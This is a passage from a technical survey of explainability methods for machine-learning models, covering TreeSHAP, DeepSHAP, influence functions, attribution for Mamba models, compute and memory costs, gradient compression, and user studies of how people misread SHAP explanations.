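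Newer algorithms mainly help with deep trees. *TreeGrad-Ranker* (2026) describes Linear TreeSHAP, which replaces the running totals with a polynomial, so that running time grows with tree depth D rather than D². *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) notes that Linear TreeSHAP is numerically unstable. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) reports speeds 15 to 30 times those of the standard SHAP package on text classifiers with trees up to 100 levels deep.

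The Saabas method, named after its inventor, needs less computation. It follows only the patient's own path through the tree and credits each test with the change in the average score. It is the closest equivalent to a decomposition method for trees. In the example, the average moves from 25 to 50 to 90, so cough gets 25 and fever 40. A second tree tests for fever first and gives a score of 80 for both symptoms and 0 otherwise. Cough matters less in this tree, but the Saabas method raises its credit from 25 to 40. TreeSHAP lowers it from 35 to 30, as the consistency property requires.

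TreeSHAP is exact only for its own treatment of missing features. Suppose everyone in the data who has a fever also has a cough. Under conditional sampling, a person with a fever would always have a cough, so the score would be 90. TreeSHAP still gives 45 because it uses the row counts at the cough test regardless of fever. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) adds an option that uses independent sampling instead. In the SHAP package, this option's running time grows in proportion to the number of background rows, according to *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025). On one large dataset, the package took 90 minutes with only 100 background rows, while the paper's own algorithm took 162 seconds with all of them.

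### DeepSHAP

DeepSHAP is the corresponding shortcut for neural networks, but it only approximates SHAP values. Instead of using thousands of masked runs, Lundberg and Lee compute SHAP values for each small component of the network, then pass them backwards from the output as multipliers, much as backpropagation does with gradients. The method assumes that the input features are independent and that the network is close enough to linear for the multipliers to be combined by multiplication.

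This can cause an error even with a single ReLU. Suppose the ReLU receives the sum of two features, 2 and −1, whose reference values are both 0. The output is 1. DeepSHAP treats the ReLU as a straight line from the reference to the actual input and assigns 2 and −1. The exact Shapley values are 1.5 and −0.5, because the second feature has no effect when it is added first.

DeepSHAP's component formulas cover linear layers, max-pooling and activation functions with one input. LSTM gates and attention multiply values together, so software that offers DeepSHAP for models containing them has to add its own rules.

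### Where exact SHAP is feasible

Some models other than trees also have an efficient exact algorithm for SHAP. Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025), in *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, study models expressed as tensor networks, which represent one enormous table of outputs as many small linked tables. They prove that computing exact SHAP values for tensor networks of arbitrary shape is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula, a problem with no known polynomial-time algorithm.

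The problem becomes tractable when the small tables form a chain, called a tensor train, because the time then grows polynomially with the size of the model. With enough processors working in parallel, it grows only with about the square of the logarithm of the number of features. The result covers decision trees, tree ensembles, linear models and linear recurrent networks, which Marzouk and colleagues show how to convert into such chains. The background data can also come from a tensor train, which allows for dependencies among the absent features, but the value function still samples these features independently of the ones that are present.

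Most neural networks are on the wrong side of this boundary. Earlier work had shown that exact SHAP is intractable even for a single sigmoid neuron with binary inputs. Marzouk and colleagues therefore turn to binarised networks, in which every weight and activation is +1 or −1, and examine which aspect of the network's shape causes the difficulty:

- Limiting the depth does not help. The problem stays hard with a single hidden layer.
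- Limiting the width, the number of neurons in a layer, makes the time polynomial.
- Limiting both the width and the neurons' thresholds makes the calculation efficient at any depth.

A binarised neuron switches on when at least R of its inputs have the values that help activate it. A chain that processes the features in order has to keep a running count of these inputs for every neuron in the layer at once. With W neurons, there are on the order of R^W combinations of counts. If R is 5, that is about 10 million combinations for 10 neurons and about 10¹⁴ for 20, whereas extra layers add only a polynomial factor. A wide, shallow network is hard because it can encode a whole logical formula with one neuron per clause.

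Current language models have thousands of neurons per layer and non-binary weights, so computing exact SHAP values for them is still practical only with a small number of features.

### Influence functions for tree ensembles

Influence functions need the gradient and curvature of the training loss. A tree ensemble has neither for its splits, because training picks a column and a threshold for each split. A small change in one training row's weight usually leaves these choices unchanged, but occasionally changes them abruptly.

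The usual substitute keeps every split fixed and considers only the leaf values, which do vary smoothly. *Finding Influential Training Samples for Gradient Boosted Decision Trees* (2018) introduced two versions. LeafRefit recomputes the leaf values without a given training row, and LeafInfluence estimates the change from a derivative. Suppose a leaf holds three rows on which the earlier trees' predictions were too low by 1, 2 and 6, and its value is the average, 3. Without the last row, the value would be 1.5, a drop of 1.5. The derivative gives a drop of only 1 because it still divides by three rows instead of two.

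In a boosted ensemble, changing one leaf also changes the errors that all later trees are fitted to correct. LeafInfluence accounts for all these effects on later trees, but Brophy, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees*, found it slower than retraining from scratch. Their alternative, BoostIn, ignores these effects and adapts TracIn by treating each tree as one training step. A tree adds to a training row's influence score only if that row falls into the same leaf as the row being explained. Across 22 datasets and four software packages, BoostIn's estimates were generally as good as LeafInfluence's or better, and it ran more than 10,000 times as fast.

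In the same experiments, leave-one-out retraining, the usual standard, identified the single most influential row, as it does by definition, but was poor at finding the most influential set of rows. Brophy and colleagues observed that removing one row often changed a few splits. These changes are real effects of that row, but they reveal little about the effect of removing many rows at once. Retraining is therefore the better choice for a claim about one row in a small table, while BoostIn is more suitable for finding a group of rows behind a prediction.

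### When weights, checkpoints or training data are missing

A user who has the final weights and the data, but no record of the training run, cannot use TracIn. They can still use gradient similarity and influence functions, whose scores Wei and colleagues interpret in this situation as sensitivity to further training.

Missing training data is a more basic problem. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) leaves this case out of its experiments because it undermines the task of dividing credit among the training examples. The influence formula scores one example at a time, so a user can still score the documents they have and estimate the curvature from a representative sample. But the top-ranked document may have far less influence than one the user has never seen. The formula will also score a text that was never in the training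 data, since any text has a gradient, so a score does not show that the model trained on the text. Determining that is a separate task, called membership inference. The training data summaries that the EU's AI Act requires do not solve the problem, because they contain no examples to score.

If the data are available but the weights are not, the user can train a substitute model and compute the scores on that. Zhang and colleagues tested this with TRAK on ResNet-9, a small image classifier. They used the linear datamodeling score (LDS) to compare each substitute's scores with the results of retraining the real model.

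| Substitute | Parameters relative to ResNet-9 | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| Same design | 1 | 0.32 |
| Same design, smaller | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Same design, deeper | 2.28 | 0.28 |
| TinyResNet | 0.015 | 0.21 |
| Plain convolutional network | 0.055 | 0.14 |
| ResNet-18 | 2.31 | 0.10 |
| Logistic regression | 0.0013 | 0.05 |

Similarity of design between the substitute and the real model mattered much more than size. Training the substitute to imitate the real model's outputs made their outputs more alike but otherwise made little difference. Two models can give the same answers and still have different gradients. ResNet-18 and ResNet-9 scored low despite belonging to the same broad family, so knowing only that a commercial model is "a transformer" may not be enough to choose a good substitute.

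The results for GPT-2 were weaker throughout. A second GPT-2 scored 0.17, and a version with two thirds of the parameters scored 0.16. An off-the-shelf GPT-2 that had not yet trained on the dataset scored 0.18, slightly above the fine-tuned model's 0.16. These scores evidently depend more on the data and architecture than on what a particular model has learned. Zhang and colleagues point out that the LDS cannot detect this, because it measures scores against a set of retrained models rather than the model the user wants to explain.

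### Mamba and the need for a rule for every layer

Unlike SHAP, contextual decomposition and its relatives need a rule for every operation, so they have to be adapted to new architectures. Even among transformers, Arras and colleagues had to adapt ALTI-Logit to the forms of attention and normalisation used in Llama models.

Mamba is a state-space model, a type of network that reads a sequence one token at a time and keeps a running state:

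new state = A × old state + B × input

The output is the state multiplied by C. Unlike in earlier state-space models, A, B and C all depend on the current token, so "good" can affect how much of "not" the state retains. Before this step, the model mixes neighbouring tokens with a small convolution and applies a nonlinear function called SiLU to the result. Afterwards, it multiplies the output by a gate.

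Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024), in *MambaLRP*, began with a simple rule, gradient times input, and looked for places where the total credit changed on its way back through the network. They found three and gave each a new rule:

- SiLU multiplies x by σ(x), a value between 0 and 1. For x = 2 the output is 1.76, but gradient times input gives 2.18. Treating σ(x) as a constant restores 1.76.
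- In the state update, A, B and C add spurious credit because they depend on the input. The new rule treats them as constants too.
- The gate doubles the credit. If it multiplies 3 by 2, gradient times input gives 6 to each factor, or 12 in total. Treating half of the product as a constant gives 3 to each.

The rule for the state update has the same drawback as freezing attention. Suppose the state after "not" is −1. At "good", A is 0.6 and the new input adds 1.0, so the state becomes 0.6 × (−1) + 1.0 = 0.4. The decomposition assigns −0.6 to "not" and +1.0 to "good", so "good" gets no credit for reducing the contribution of "not" from −1 to −0.6.

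*LaTIM* (Pitorro and Treviso, 2025) works forwards through the model, splitting each layer's output into one share per token. SiLU makes this difficult because the convolution before it has already mixed the tokens. If two tokens' shares are 2 and −1, SiLU of their sum is 0.73, but applying SiLU to each share separately gives 1.76 and −0.27, which add up to 1.49. Pitorro and Treviso still apply it separately because this had the smallest error of the approximations they tried. Retraining Mamba without this SiLU makes the split exact, but the explanation is then of a different model from the one the user started with.

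Mamba-2, the successor to Mamba, adds a normalisation layer after the gate. LaTIM has a rule for this layer, but MambaLRP covers only the original Mamba. On a copying task where the correct source of each token is known, LaTIM reached an AUC of 0.88 on the original Mamba and 0.98 on Mamba-2. MambaLRP scored 0.40 on the original, below the 0.5 expected by chance, although it had done best in the tests in its own paper.

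In *READ*, Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026) apply the forward approach to VideoMamba, a video classifier, and note that earlier rules for LSTMs do not transfer directly to Mamba. With A, B and C fixed, a single forward pass splits the state exactly into token shares. The step from the state to the logit is approximate, and it is complicated by the final normalisation layer, which removes the vector's length. A token that only makes the vector longer therefore cannot change the logit, but multiplying the shares by the classifier's weights would still give it credit. To avoid this, they measure each share along the directions that affect the logit.

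Arras and colleagues suggest a quick check that applies to any software of this kind. With all the biases in the network set to zero, the LRP scores should add up to the logit. A mismatch points to a missing or faulty rule, but a match does not prove that the rules divide the credit well.

### Commercial models that return only text

Masking still works with a service that returns text without scores. If the answer is one of a few options, such as "approve" or "reject", the value function can be the share of repeated runs that return the original answer. With 20 runs per subset, an estimate of a true share of 50 percent has a standard error of 11 percentage points. Covering all 1,024 subsets of a ten-sentence prompt would take 20,480 calls, so most users would also have to sample subsets.

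Setting the service to return its most likely answer every time reduces the noise, but it hides gradual effects. A sentence whose removal lowers the probability of "reject" from 99 to 60 percent would appear to have no effect. For open-ended answers, the user has to measure how similar each new answer is to the original. The SHAP values then explain that similarity score, and a change of wording may count as much as a change of conclusion. The user also cannot mask any instructions that the provider adds to the prompt, so their effect becomes part of the baseline.

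Another option is to record many of the service's answers, train a tree ensemble to imitate them and apply TreeSHAP to the ensemble, a practice that *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* mentions. The resulting values are exact for the ensemble, but they are informative about the service only to the extent that the two agree. The user should measure that agreement on prompts that were not used to train the ensemble.

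For a closed commercial model, influence scores would require the provider's training data and a substitute model of similar design, and outsiders seldom have either. Contextual decomposition is impossible without the model's internal values. A user can run it on an open model that gives the same answer to the same prompt, but the result is only a hypothesis about the closed model. If the open model's answer depends on an interaction between "not" and "very good", the user can remove each part in turn, then both, and check whether the closed model's answers change in the same way.

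## What an explanation costs to compute

Removing two phrases from a prompt, separately and then together, takes three extra model runs, few enough for almost anyone to do. A full explanation can take anywhere from one run to tens of millions. A user does some of the computation only once for a given model and dataset, such as estimating the curvature of the training loss, and does the rest for every output explained. SHAP and contextual decomposition need almost no one-time computation. Influence functions need a very large amount, so their average computation per explanation depends on how many outputs the user explains.

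The forward pass is a convenient unit for both parts. A backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass, because it computes gradients for the weights as well as for the values between layers. Computing one gradient takes a forward and a backward pass, which is equivalent to about three forward passes.

### A budget for a 100-word text

Suppose a language model trained on 5 million 100-word texts classifies a 100-word review. The table gives the approximate compute each method needs, measured in forward passes.

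| Explanation | Fixed cost | Cost per explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values for single words | 0 | 2¹⁰⁰, or 1.3 × 10³⁰ |
| SPEX | 0 | 20,000 |
| ProxySPEX | 0 | 2,000 |
| Contextual decomposition, every word | 0 | 100 |
| Contextual decomposition, every phrase of adjacent words | 0 | 5,050 |
| Influence functions | 30 million | 3, plus comparisons with the training gradients |

Exact Shapley values are out of reach on any hardware. At a billion runs per second, they would take about 40 trillion years.

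The SHAP-type figures assume that a single mask token replaces each missing word. Averaging over 100 background texts instead would multiply the figures by 100. The figures also grow faster than the length of the text, because Butler and colleagues set the number of masks in proportion to n log₂ n for n features, a rule of thumb from the theory of recovering sparse signals. A text of 1,000 words therefore needs 15 times as many runs as one of 100 words, and each run processes ten times as much text.

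Contextual decomposition needs about one pass per phrase, or two if the software carries both β and γ through every layer. DePass scores all the words in a single pass, but carrying 100 shares takes roughly as much arithmetic as 100 ordinary passes.

Influence functions take 15 million passes to compute one gradient for each training text, and another 15 million to fit the curvature. Each round of training also computes one gradient per text, so this fixed computation is about the same as two more rounds of training.

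### Spreading the cost over many queries

In training-data attribution, an output to be explained is called a query. The 30 million passes divide among the queries as follows.

| Number of queries | Share of the fixed cost per query |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30,000,000 |
| 100 | 300,000 |
| 1,500 | 20,000 |
| 10,000 | 3,000 |
| 15,000 | 2,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 30 |

An influence explanation therefore takes as much compute as a SPEX explanation at 1,500 queries and as much as a ProxySPEX explanation at 15,000. A journalist tracing one strange answer has to run the whole sweep, while a company auditing every complaint about its model may find that influence scores take little compute per complaint.

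These figures assume that the queries can share the training gradients. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) describes software that offers two ways to do this. It can save the gradients to disk and compare them with new queries later, or compute each gradient once, compare it with a list of queries fixed in advance, and keep only the scores. The second option needs little storage, but a query added later requires a new sweep of 15 million passes.

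The table also leaves out the compute needed to compare gradients. A forward pass takes about two operations per weight for each of the 100 words (counting one token per word), while comparing two full gradients takes about two per weight in total. Each comparison therefore takes a hundredth of the compute of a pass, and comparing a query with 5 million texts takes as much as 50,000 passes, far more than the 3,000 in the table. Compressing the gradients a thousandfold reduces this to 50 passes, so the low compute per query is realistic only with compressed gradients.

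The choice of curvature estimate has a smaller effect on the amount of computation. EK-FAC's extra sweep raises the fixed computation to 45 million passes, or 4,500 per query when spread over 10,000 queries. A user can reduce this by fitting the curvature on a sample of the training data.

### Memory and storage

For some explanations, memory becomes the limit before time does. In a model with a width of 4,096, the ordinary values for a text of 1,000 tokens take up about 8 MB per layer at two bytes per number. To score every token, DePass, a method by Hong and colleagues, splits each value into 1,000 shares, one per token. The shares take up 1,000 × 1,000 × 4,096 × 2 bytes, or about 8 GB per layer. The software can discard one layer's shares after computing the next, but keeping them for all 32 layers of a model, to see where the credit arose, would take about 260 GB.

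This memory grows with the square of the text's length, so 2,000 tokens need about 33 GB per layer. Scoring fewer components needs much less memory. For example, splitting the values among 32 attention heads and a remainder takes 0.27 GB for the same 1,000 tokens. Contextual decomposition keeps only two shares at a time, so it needs little more than twice the ordinary memory.

The main problem for influence functions is storing the training gradients. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *dattri-LLM* that the gradient of a linear layer is a sum over tokens, where each term is the product of the layer's input and the gradient at its output. Storing these two sets of vectors instead preserves the gradient exactly and takes less space when the text is short. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, that means fewer than 2,048 tokens.

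The next table applies this to Qwen2.5-7B, whose attention and feed-forward layers hold about 6.5 billion weights. The figures are for texts of 100 tokens, with each number stored in two bytes.

| Form of the gradient | One training text | 5 million texts |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 13 GB | 65,000 TB |
| Exact, as two sets of vectors | 0.5 GB | 2,500 TB |
| Compressed to 64 × 64 numbers per layer | 1.6 MB | 8 TB |
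| Compressed to 65,536 numbers in total | 0.13 MB | 0.7 TB |
| Compressed to 8,192 numbers in total | 0.016 MB | 0.08 TB |

Only the compressed forms are practical for a dataset of this size. The exact form is still useful for a few thousand texts, or for gradients that the software uses immediately and discards.

### Measured times for scoring words

In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) timed eight methods on film reviews, using one graphics processor with 48 GB of memory. The figures are average seconds per review.

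| Method | Main computation | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | One forward pass | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Grad-ELLM | Gradients combined with attention | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Saliency | One gradient | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Input × gradient | One gradient | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| DeepLIFT | Gradient-like pass relative to a reference input | 0.95 | 1.35 |
| Integrated Gradients | 16 gradients | 6.45 | 9.05 |
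| ReAGent | Repeated word replacement with a second model | 17.5 | 18.7 |
| Value Zeroing | Many runs with tokens zeroed | 45.2 | 47.8 |

Counting passes roughly predicts the order of the running times, but not their ratios. One gradient took twice as long as one forward pass rather than the predicted three times, probably because each explanation also has fixed overheads. Huang and Chan's Grad-ELLM needs gradients only at selected attention layers, so its backward pass can stop early.

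The timings do not include SHAP, influence functions or contextual decomposition. If a masked run takes no longer than the 0.31 seconds for attention weights, 2,000 ProxySPEX runs on the 8-billion-parameter model would take about 10 minutes and 20,000 SPEX runs about 1 hour 45 minutes. Processing several masked texts together would shorten both times.

ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many model runs as SPEX, but it is not ten times faster. Butler and colleagues measured speedups of about 3 times on DistilBERT, a small text model, and 5 times on a larger image-and-text model. ProxySPEX also spends time fitting boosted trees, which matters less as the model being explained gets larger.

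The slower methods in the table were not reliably better. Huang and Chan tested the methods by zeroing words at random, with probabilities that depended on the scores, and kept the expected number of words equal for all methods. When high-scoring words were more likely to be zeroed, Value Zeroing and ReAGent did slightly worse than random scores on Llama (0.766 and 0.761, compared with 0.779) and slightly better on Mistral. Both beat random scores when high-scoring words were more likely to be kept. ReAGent might have done better with more computation, since Huang and Chan limited its search to make the experiment feasible.

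*DECAF* (You, 2026) counts the passes for several methods that explain image classifiers. Integrated Gradients uses 16 forward and 16 backward passes, equivalent to 48 forward passes. Occlusion uses 49 forward passes, and RISE, which averages over random masks, uses 256. The paper's own method uses 18. It compares the model's scores for an image and an altered copy while gradually revealing both.

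Methods that use only forward passes also save memory, because they don't have to keep each layer's values for a backward pass. On a vision model with about a billion parameters, You's method matched a strong gradient-based method while running 4.75 times as fast and using 2.36 times less peak memory.

### Measured speeds for training data

Liu and colleagues compared their library, dattri-LLM, with three others on Qwen models of different sizes. Each library scored 512 training sequences of 512 tokens on four H200 GPUs with 141 GB of memory each. The table gives each library's speed with EK-FAC in sequences per second, with the time to fit the curvature included.

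| Library | 0.5B parameters | 7B | 32B | 110B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dattri-LLM | 337 | 83.9 | 16.1 | 5.6 |
| LogIX | 49.9 | 24.2 | 6.9 | – |
| Kronfluence | 8.3 | – | – | – |
| Bergson | 2.9 | 0.5 | – | – |

A dash means the run exceeded the available memory. At dattri-LLM's rates, 5 million sequences would take about 17 hours for the 7-billion-parameter model and more than 10 days for the largest one. The texts in the 100-word budget are much shorter, so they would take less time.

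The libraries differ in speed partly because they do different calculations. In this test, dattri-LLM and LogIX compressed the gradients, while Bergson and Kronfluence computed the curvature at full size. Full-size curvature requires a long calculation for each layer, regardless of the number of sequences. With only 512 sequences in the test, that calculation greatly reduced the average speed, so Bergson's 0.5 sequences per second is not a reliable guide to its speed on millions of texts.

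In a second, fairer test, Liu and colleagues used full gradients for all three libraries on a model with 410 million parameters. Scoring 1,024 sequences took 223 seconds with dattri-LLM, 278 with Bergson and 347 with Kronfluence. For plain gradient similarity with compressed gradients, Bergson was 2 seconds faster than dattri-LLM.

Part of dattri-LLM's speed comes from choosing, for each layer, between the full gradient and the two sets of vectors. Comparing texts through the vectors means comparing every token of one text with every token of the other, so the computation grows with the square of the text length. Building the full gradient takes more computation at first but makes each later comparison faster. Always using full gradients took 16 to 50 percent longer than choosing by layer for texts of up to 512 tokens, and always using the vectors took about 17 percent longer at 2,048 tokens.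 The choice does not change the scores, apart from rounding.

The measurements also suggest that budgeting a full second sweep to fit the curvature overestimates the work. If fitting the curvature doubled the work, K-FAC would run at half the speed of gradient similarity. In dattri-LLM, it ran at 58 to 86 percent of gradient similarity's speed, perhaps because the software can reuse gradients it has already computed.

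Memory limits both the choice of method and the size of the model. With eight A100 GPUs, Quirke and colleagues could run gradient similarity in Bergson on a 72-billion-parameter model, but they could run EK-FAC only on a 14-billion-parameter one.

### Grouping words and training an explainer

The simplest way to reduce the computation SHAP needs is to score larger pieces of the input, such as the review's sentences. Ten sentences would take 1,024 model runs. The scores are less detailed, though, because a phrase like "not very good" gets no score of its own, and a sentence with one strongly positive and one strongly negative phrase may score close to zero.

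A user can recover some detail by scoring the sentences first and then the ten words of the most important one, which takes 2,048 runs in total. The word scores would measure each word's effect while the other nine sentences stay in place. They would not show interactions between words in different sentences.

Another option is to train a second model to predict the scores directly, as FastSHAP does. Each explanation then takes about one pass of the second model. If training it took 10 million runs of the original model, this approach would use less computation overall than ProxySPEX, at 2,000 runs per text, after about 5,000 explanations. But the predicted scores can be wrong for unfamiliar inputs, and the second model has to be retrained whenever the original changes. Comparing the predictions with a slower method's scores on a sample of new inputs would show whether they are still accurate.

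### Compressing gradients

Random projection replaces each gradient with a much shorter list of random combinations of its entries, which approximately preserves the similarity between gradients. In *Influcoder*, Kachler, Sileo and Denis (2026) measured how much this approximation changes rankings on a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Rankings from 8,192 numbers per gradient had a correlation of 0.955 with rankings from the full gradients, and using 65,536 numbers raised it only to 0.974. Larger models needed larger projections for the same quality.

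That test covers plain gradient similarity. Compression can do more harm when the method also estimates curvature or follows the training run. Liu and colleagues trained models on 512 short sequences and then, for each of 50 sequences, replayed the training without it. The table gives each method's average correlation with the resulting changes in loss, and the total time for 64 queries on one B200 graphics processor.

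| Method | GPT-2: correlation | GPT-2: seconds | OLMo 3 7B: correlation | OLMo 3 7B: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW influence, full gradients | 0.85 | 1,137 | out of memory | – |
| AdamW influence, 8,192 entries per layer | 0.76 | 28 | 0.63 | 170 |
| AdamW influence, 512 entries per layer | 0.68 | 10 | 0.44 | 73 |
| EK-FAC, full | 0.66 | 17 | 0.40 | 3,444 |
| EK-FAC, compressed | 0.70 | 15 | 0.30 | 126 |
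| TrackStar | 0.52 | 34 | 0.37 | 368 |
| MAGIC | 0.83 | 1,265 | out of memory | – |

AdamW influence follows the steps of the AdamW optimiser. The reduced versions keep randomly chosen entries of the gradient and average the scores over ten random selections. On GPT-2, keeping 8,192 entries per layer made the calculation 40 times faster and lowered the correlation from 0.85 to 0.76, which is a good trade-off for most purposes. Compressing EK-FAC didn't lower its correlation on GPT-2 but reduced it by a quarter on the larger model. A user therefore can't assume that a compression level tested on a small model will be adequate for a large one.

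MAGIC differentiates through the whole training run separately for each query, so there is no large one-time computation for queries to share. Quirke and colleagues found that it predicted the results of retraining a fine-tuned GPT-2 almost perfectly, with a linear datamodeling score of 0.98, compared with 0.26 for EK-FAC and 0.18 for TrackStar. They advise users to choose the method closest to MAGIC that their budget allows, which is sensible for a few important queries about a small fine-tuning run. For large numbers of queries, they recommend methods such as TrackStar and EK-FAC with a reusable store of gradients.

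People who control the training have two more options. They can collect gradients while training the model, which Quirke and colleagues estimate adds 17 percent to the running time, far less than a separate sweep. These gradients come from successive versions of the model, so they are better suited to methods that follow the training run than to influence functions for the final model. They can also fine-tune with LoRA, which freezes the model and trains small added matrices. Gradients for those matrices have hundreds or thousands of times fewer entries, but the scores don't cover what the frozen part learned earlier.

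### Scoring a sample of the corpus

Sindlinger and colleagues reduced the computation by fitting the curvature on the same sample of sentences that they scored. Their models were also fairly small, but they still estimate that reproducing all their experiments, including training, would take about 730 hours on a single graphics processor.

Sampling the corpus is a reasonable way to estimate how often a certain kind of sentence ranks highly, but a poor way to find the particular sentence behind an output. A sample of 5 percent will contain, on average, only 0.5 of the ten most influential sentences. The search will still return ten results, and a reader can't tell from their scores that nearly all the best candidates are missing. Sindlinger and colleagues acknowledge that the sentences they left out might have changed their results.

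A two-stage search misses fewer influential sentences. A keyword search can first select likely candidates from the whole corpus, and influence scores can then rank them. It still misses influential sentences that share no words with the query.

### Distilling rankings into an encoder

Influcoder avoids computing a gradient for every training text. Kachler and colleagues first compute real gradients for a few thousand texts and record how similar they are to the gradients of example queries. They then train an encoder, a small model that turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar gradients get similar lists. After that, scoring a training text takes one pass of the encoder. The smallest encoder has 68 million parameters and produces 512 numbers per text, so the lists for 5 million texts take up about 5 GB at two bytes per number.

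For a target model with 4 billion parameters, the encoder was 35 times as fast as LoGRA on the target and 18 times as fast as LoGRA on a smaller stand-in with 1.7 billion parameters. Including set-up, the encoder took less total computation than LoGRA on the stand-in after about 25,000 texts, and less than LESS, which uses LoRA gradients, after 7,100.

Kachler and colleagues also tested the encoder on two practical tasks. The first was to find 66 toxic examples among about 10,000 conversations, scored by the area under the precision–recall curve. The second was to find training sentences that state a given fact, scored by the share of relevant sentences found in the top 50. A perfect score on either task is 1.

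| Method | Toxic examples: score | Seconds | Facts: score | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influcoder | 0.65 | 126, plus 247 for set-up | 0.46 | 7, plus 462 for set-up |
| Same encoder without this training | 0.54 | 126 | 0.28 | 8 |
| LESS | 0.66 | 4,801 | 0.50 | 2,607 |
| Gradient similarity | 0.63 | 1,373 | 0.49 | 889 |
| BM25 | 0.29 | – | 0.35 | – |

The encoder performed nearly as well as the gradient methods with a fraction of the compute, even including set-up. It also did better than the untrained encoder, which shows that it learned something beyond general similarity of meaning. But both tasks reward finding texts of a certain kind, and neither involved retraining the model to check whether the texts had influenced it. The encoder also imitates gradient similarity without correcting for curvature, so it inherits the errors of that approximation.

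The main speed comparison is also weak evidence about explaining a single output. Kachler and colleagues averaged each training text's influence over 800 queries and measured how well the encoder reproduced that average ranking. An encoder could do this well by recognising texts that are influential in general, while ranking them poorly for individual queries.

The encoder is also unreliable on data unlike its training data. One version's ranking had a correlation of 0.60 with the true ranking on the kind of instruction data it was trained on, but only 0.06 on ordinary web text. Before using such an encoder on a new collection, a user should compute real gradients for a few hundred of the collection's texts and check that the encoder ranks them similarly.

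## What people learn from each kind of explanation

The three methods present their results in different forms, and each form suggests a conclusion that the numbers do not support. For "not very good", SHAP produces a chart with a long negative bar for "not", a barely visible one for "very" and a short positive one for "good". Influence functions produce a list of training reviews, each with its label and a score. ACD, which extends contextual decomposition, produces a tree of phrases with a score for each.

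| Method | What the reader sees | What it means | Tempting misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | One signed bar per feature | The feature's average contribution to the gap between this output and a reference | Changing the feature would move the output by that amount |
| Influence functions | A ranked list of training examples | The estimated effect of giving each example slightly more weight in training | The model gave this output because it had seen a similar example |
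| ACD | A tree of phrases with scores | The share of this output that the decomposition rules assign to each phrase | The model treats the phrase this way wherever it occurs |

### Filling in the missing parts

Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) argue in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* that people make sense of an AI system's output much as they make sense of another person's behaviour. People look for a cause in the world, how the actor understood it, and what would have happened otherwise. In one of the paper's examples, a self-driving car crashes while doing 50 km/h in a 20 km/h zone. Debris on the camera is the cause, the software's misreading of the speed sign is the understanding, and the contrast is the same drive with a clean camera. Someone who hears only about the debris has to guess how the software read the sign and what would have happened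 with a clean camera.

Most AI explanations supply only some of these parts. Suppose a sentiment model labels "Best Mexican I've ever had!" as positive, and the explanation highlights "Mexican". From that highlight, one reader could reasonably conclude that the model responds to the country and would treat "Indian" differently, while another could just as reasonably conclude that it responds to the type of food and would treat "fish" differently.

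A training example is even more open to interpretation, because it doesn't show which of its features affected the model's prediction. If a model labels a cat as a carnivore and influence functions return a photograph of a tiger, a reader will probably assume that the model has learned something the two animals share, such as stripes. If the model wrongly labels a lion as a non-carnivore and the method returns the same photograph, the reader is more likely to look for something the tiger has and the lion lacks.

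The gap that Jacovi and colleagues describe also exists for phrase trees, which they do not discuss. Besides trees for single reviews, Singh and colleagues list the words and phrases with the most extreme average scores across many film reviews. "Sleep" is among the most negative single words. Its score may come from phrases like one further down the list, about plot flaws that fans "could correct in their sleep", but a reader could take it to mean that any mention of sleep counts against a film. The average does not show whether the model would also score "worth losing sleep over" as negative.

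Jacovi and colleagues consider an explanation successful if the model's other outputs don't contradict the reader's understanding of the model. They see faithfulness as helpful but not required. By that standard, a perfectly faithful SHAP chart fails if its reader draws the wrong conclusion from it. They recommend letting readers change the input and see how the model responds, so that readers can discover their wrong guesses. Their analysis is theoretical, and they did not test it on people.

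### SHAP bars as advice

Lundberg and Lee ran the first user study of SHAP in 2017 to test whether its scores match how people divide credit. They told 30 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, about a sickness score that is 5 for a patient with only a fever or only a cough, 2 for a patient with both and 0 for a patient with neither. The participants divided a score of 2 between the two symptoms. Another 52 people divided a $5 prize among three men who had answered five, four and no questions correctly, where the best individual result set the prize. SHAP gives each symptom 1 point and the men $3, $2 and nothing. The most common human answers were much closer to SHAP's than to those of LIME or DeepLIFT, an earlier method that scores features relative to a reference input.

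These participants knew the whole rule before they began, so the study could not show whether SHAP values teach anyone how an unfamiliar model works. The values can also mislead. In the sickness story, curing the cough would raise the sickness score from 2 to 5, but a reader who sees that each symptom has a SHAP value of +1 might expect the score to fall by 1.

Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, observed this kind of mistake in interviews with nine people who had no training in machine learning. A small neural network had scored a fictional applicant, Alex, for a higher credit-card limit. The participants saw SHAP bars for his six features and answered four questions:

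- Which three features had the biggest impact on the score?
- Did the current value of a given feature help or hurt?
- Would the score rise or fall if that value increased?
- What could Alex change to raise his score from 31 to 50?

All nine participants used the bars as intended for the first two questions. The bars do not contain the answers to the last two, but few participants noticed. Four read a bar's sign and size as the effect of changing the feature, and three read the bars' directions as instructions for improving the score. One reasoned that features with negative bars must have low values, which Alex should increase. But a negative bar could also belong to a value that is too high, such as a large number of loans.

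The participants also overinterpreted the two other explanations they saw, so the problem is not limited to SHAP. One used curves to show how the score changes as one feature varies, and all nine participants judged a feature's importance from the shape of its curve. The other showed the smallest set of changes that would reach the desired score, and seven participants assumed that the features in that set were the most important.

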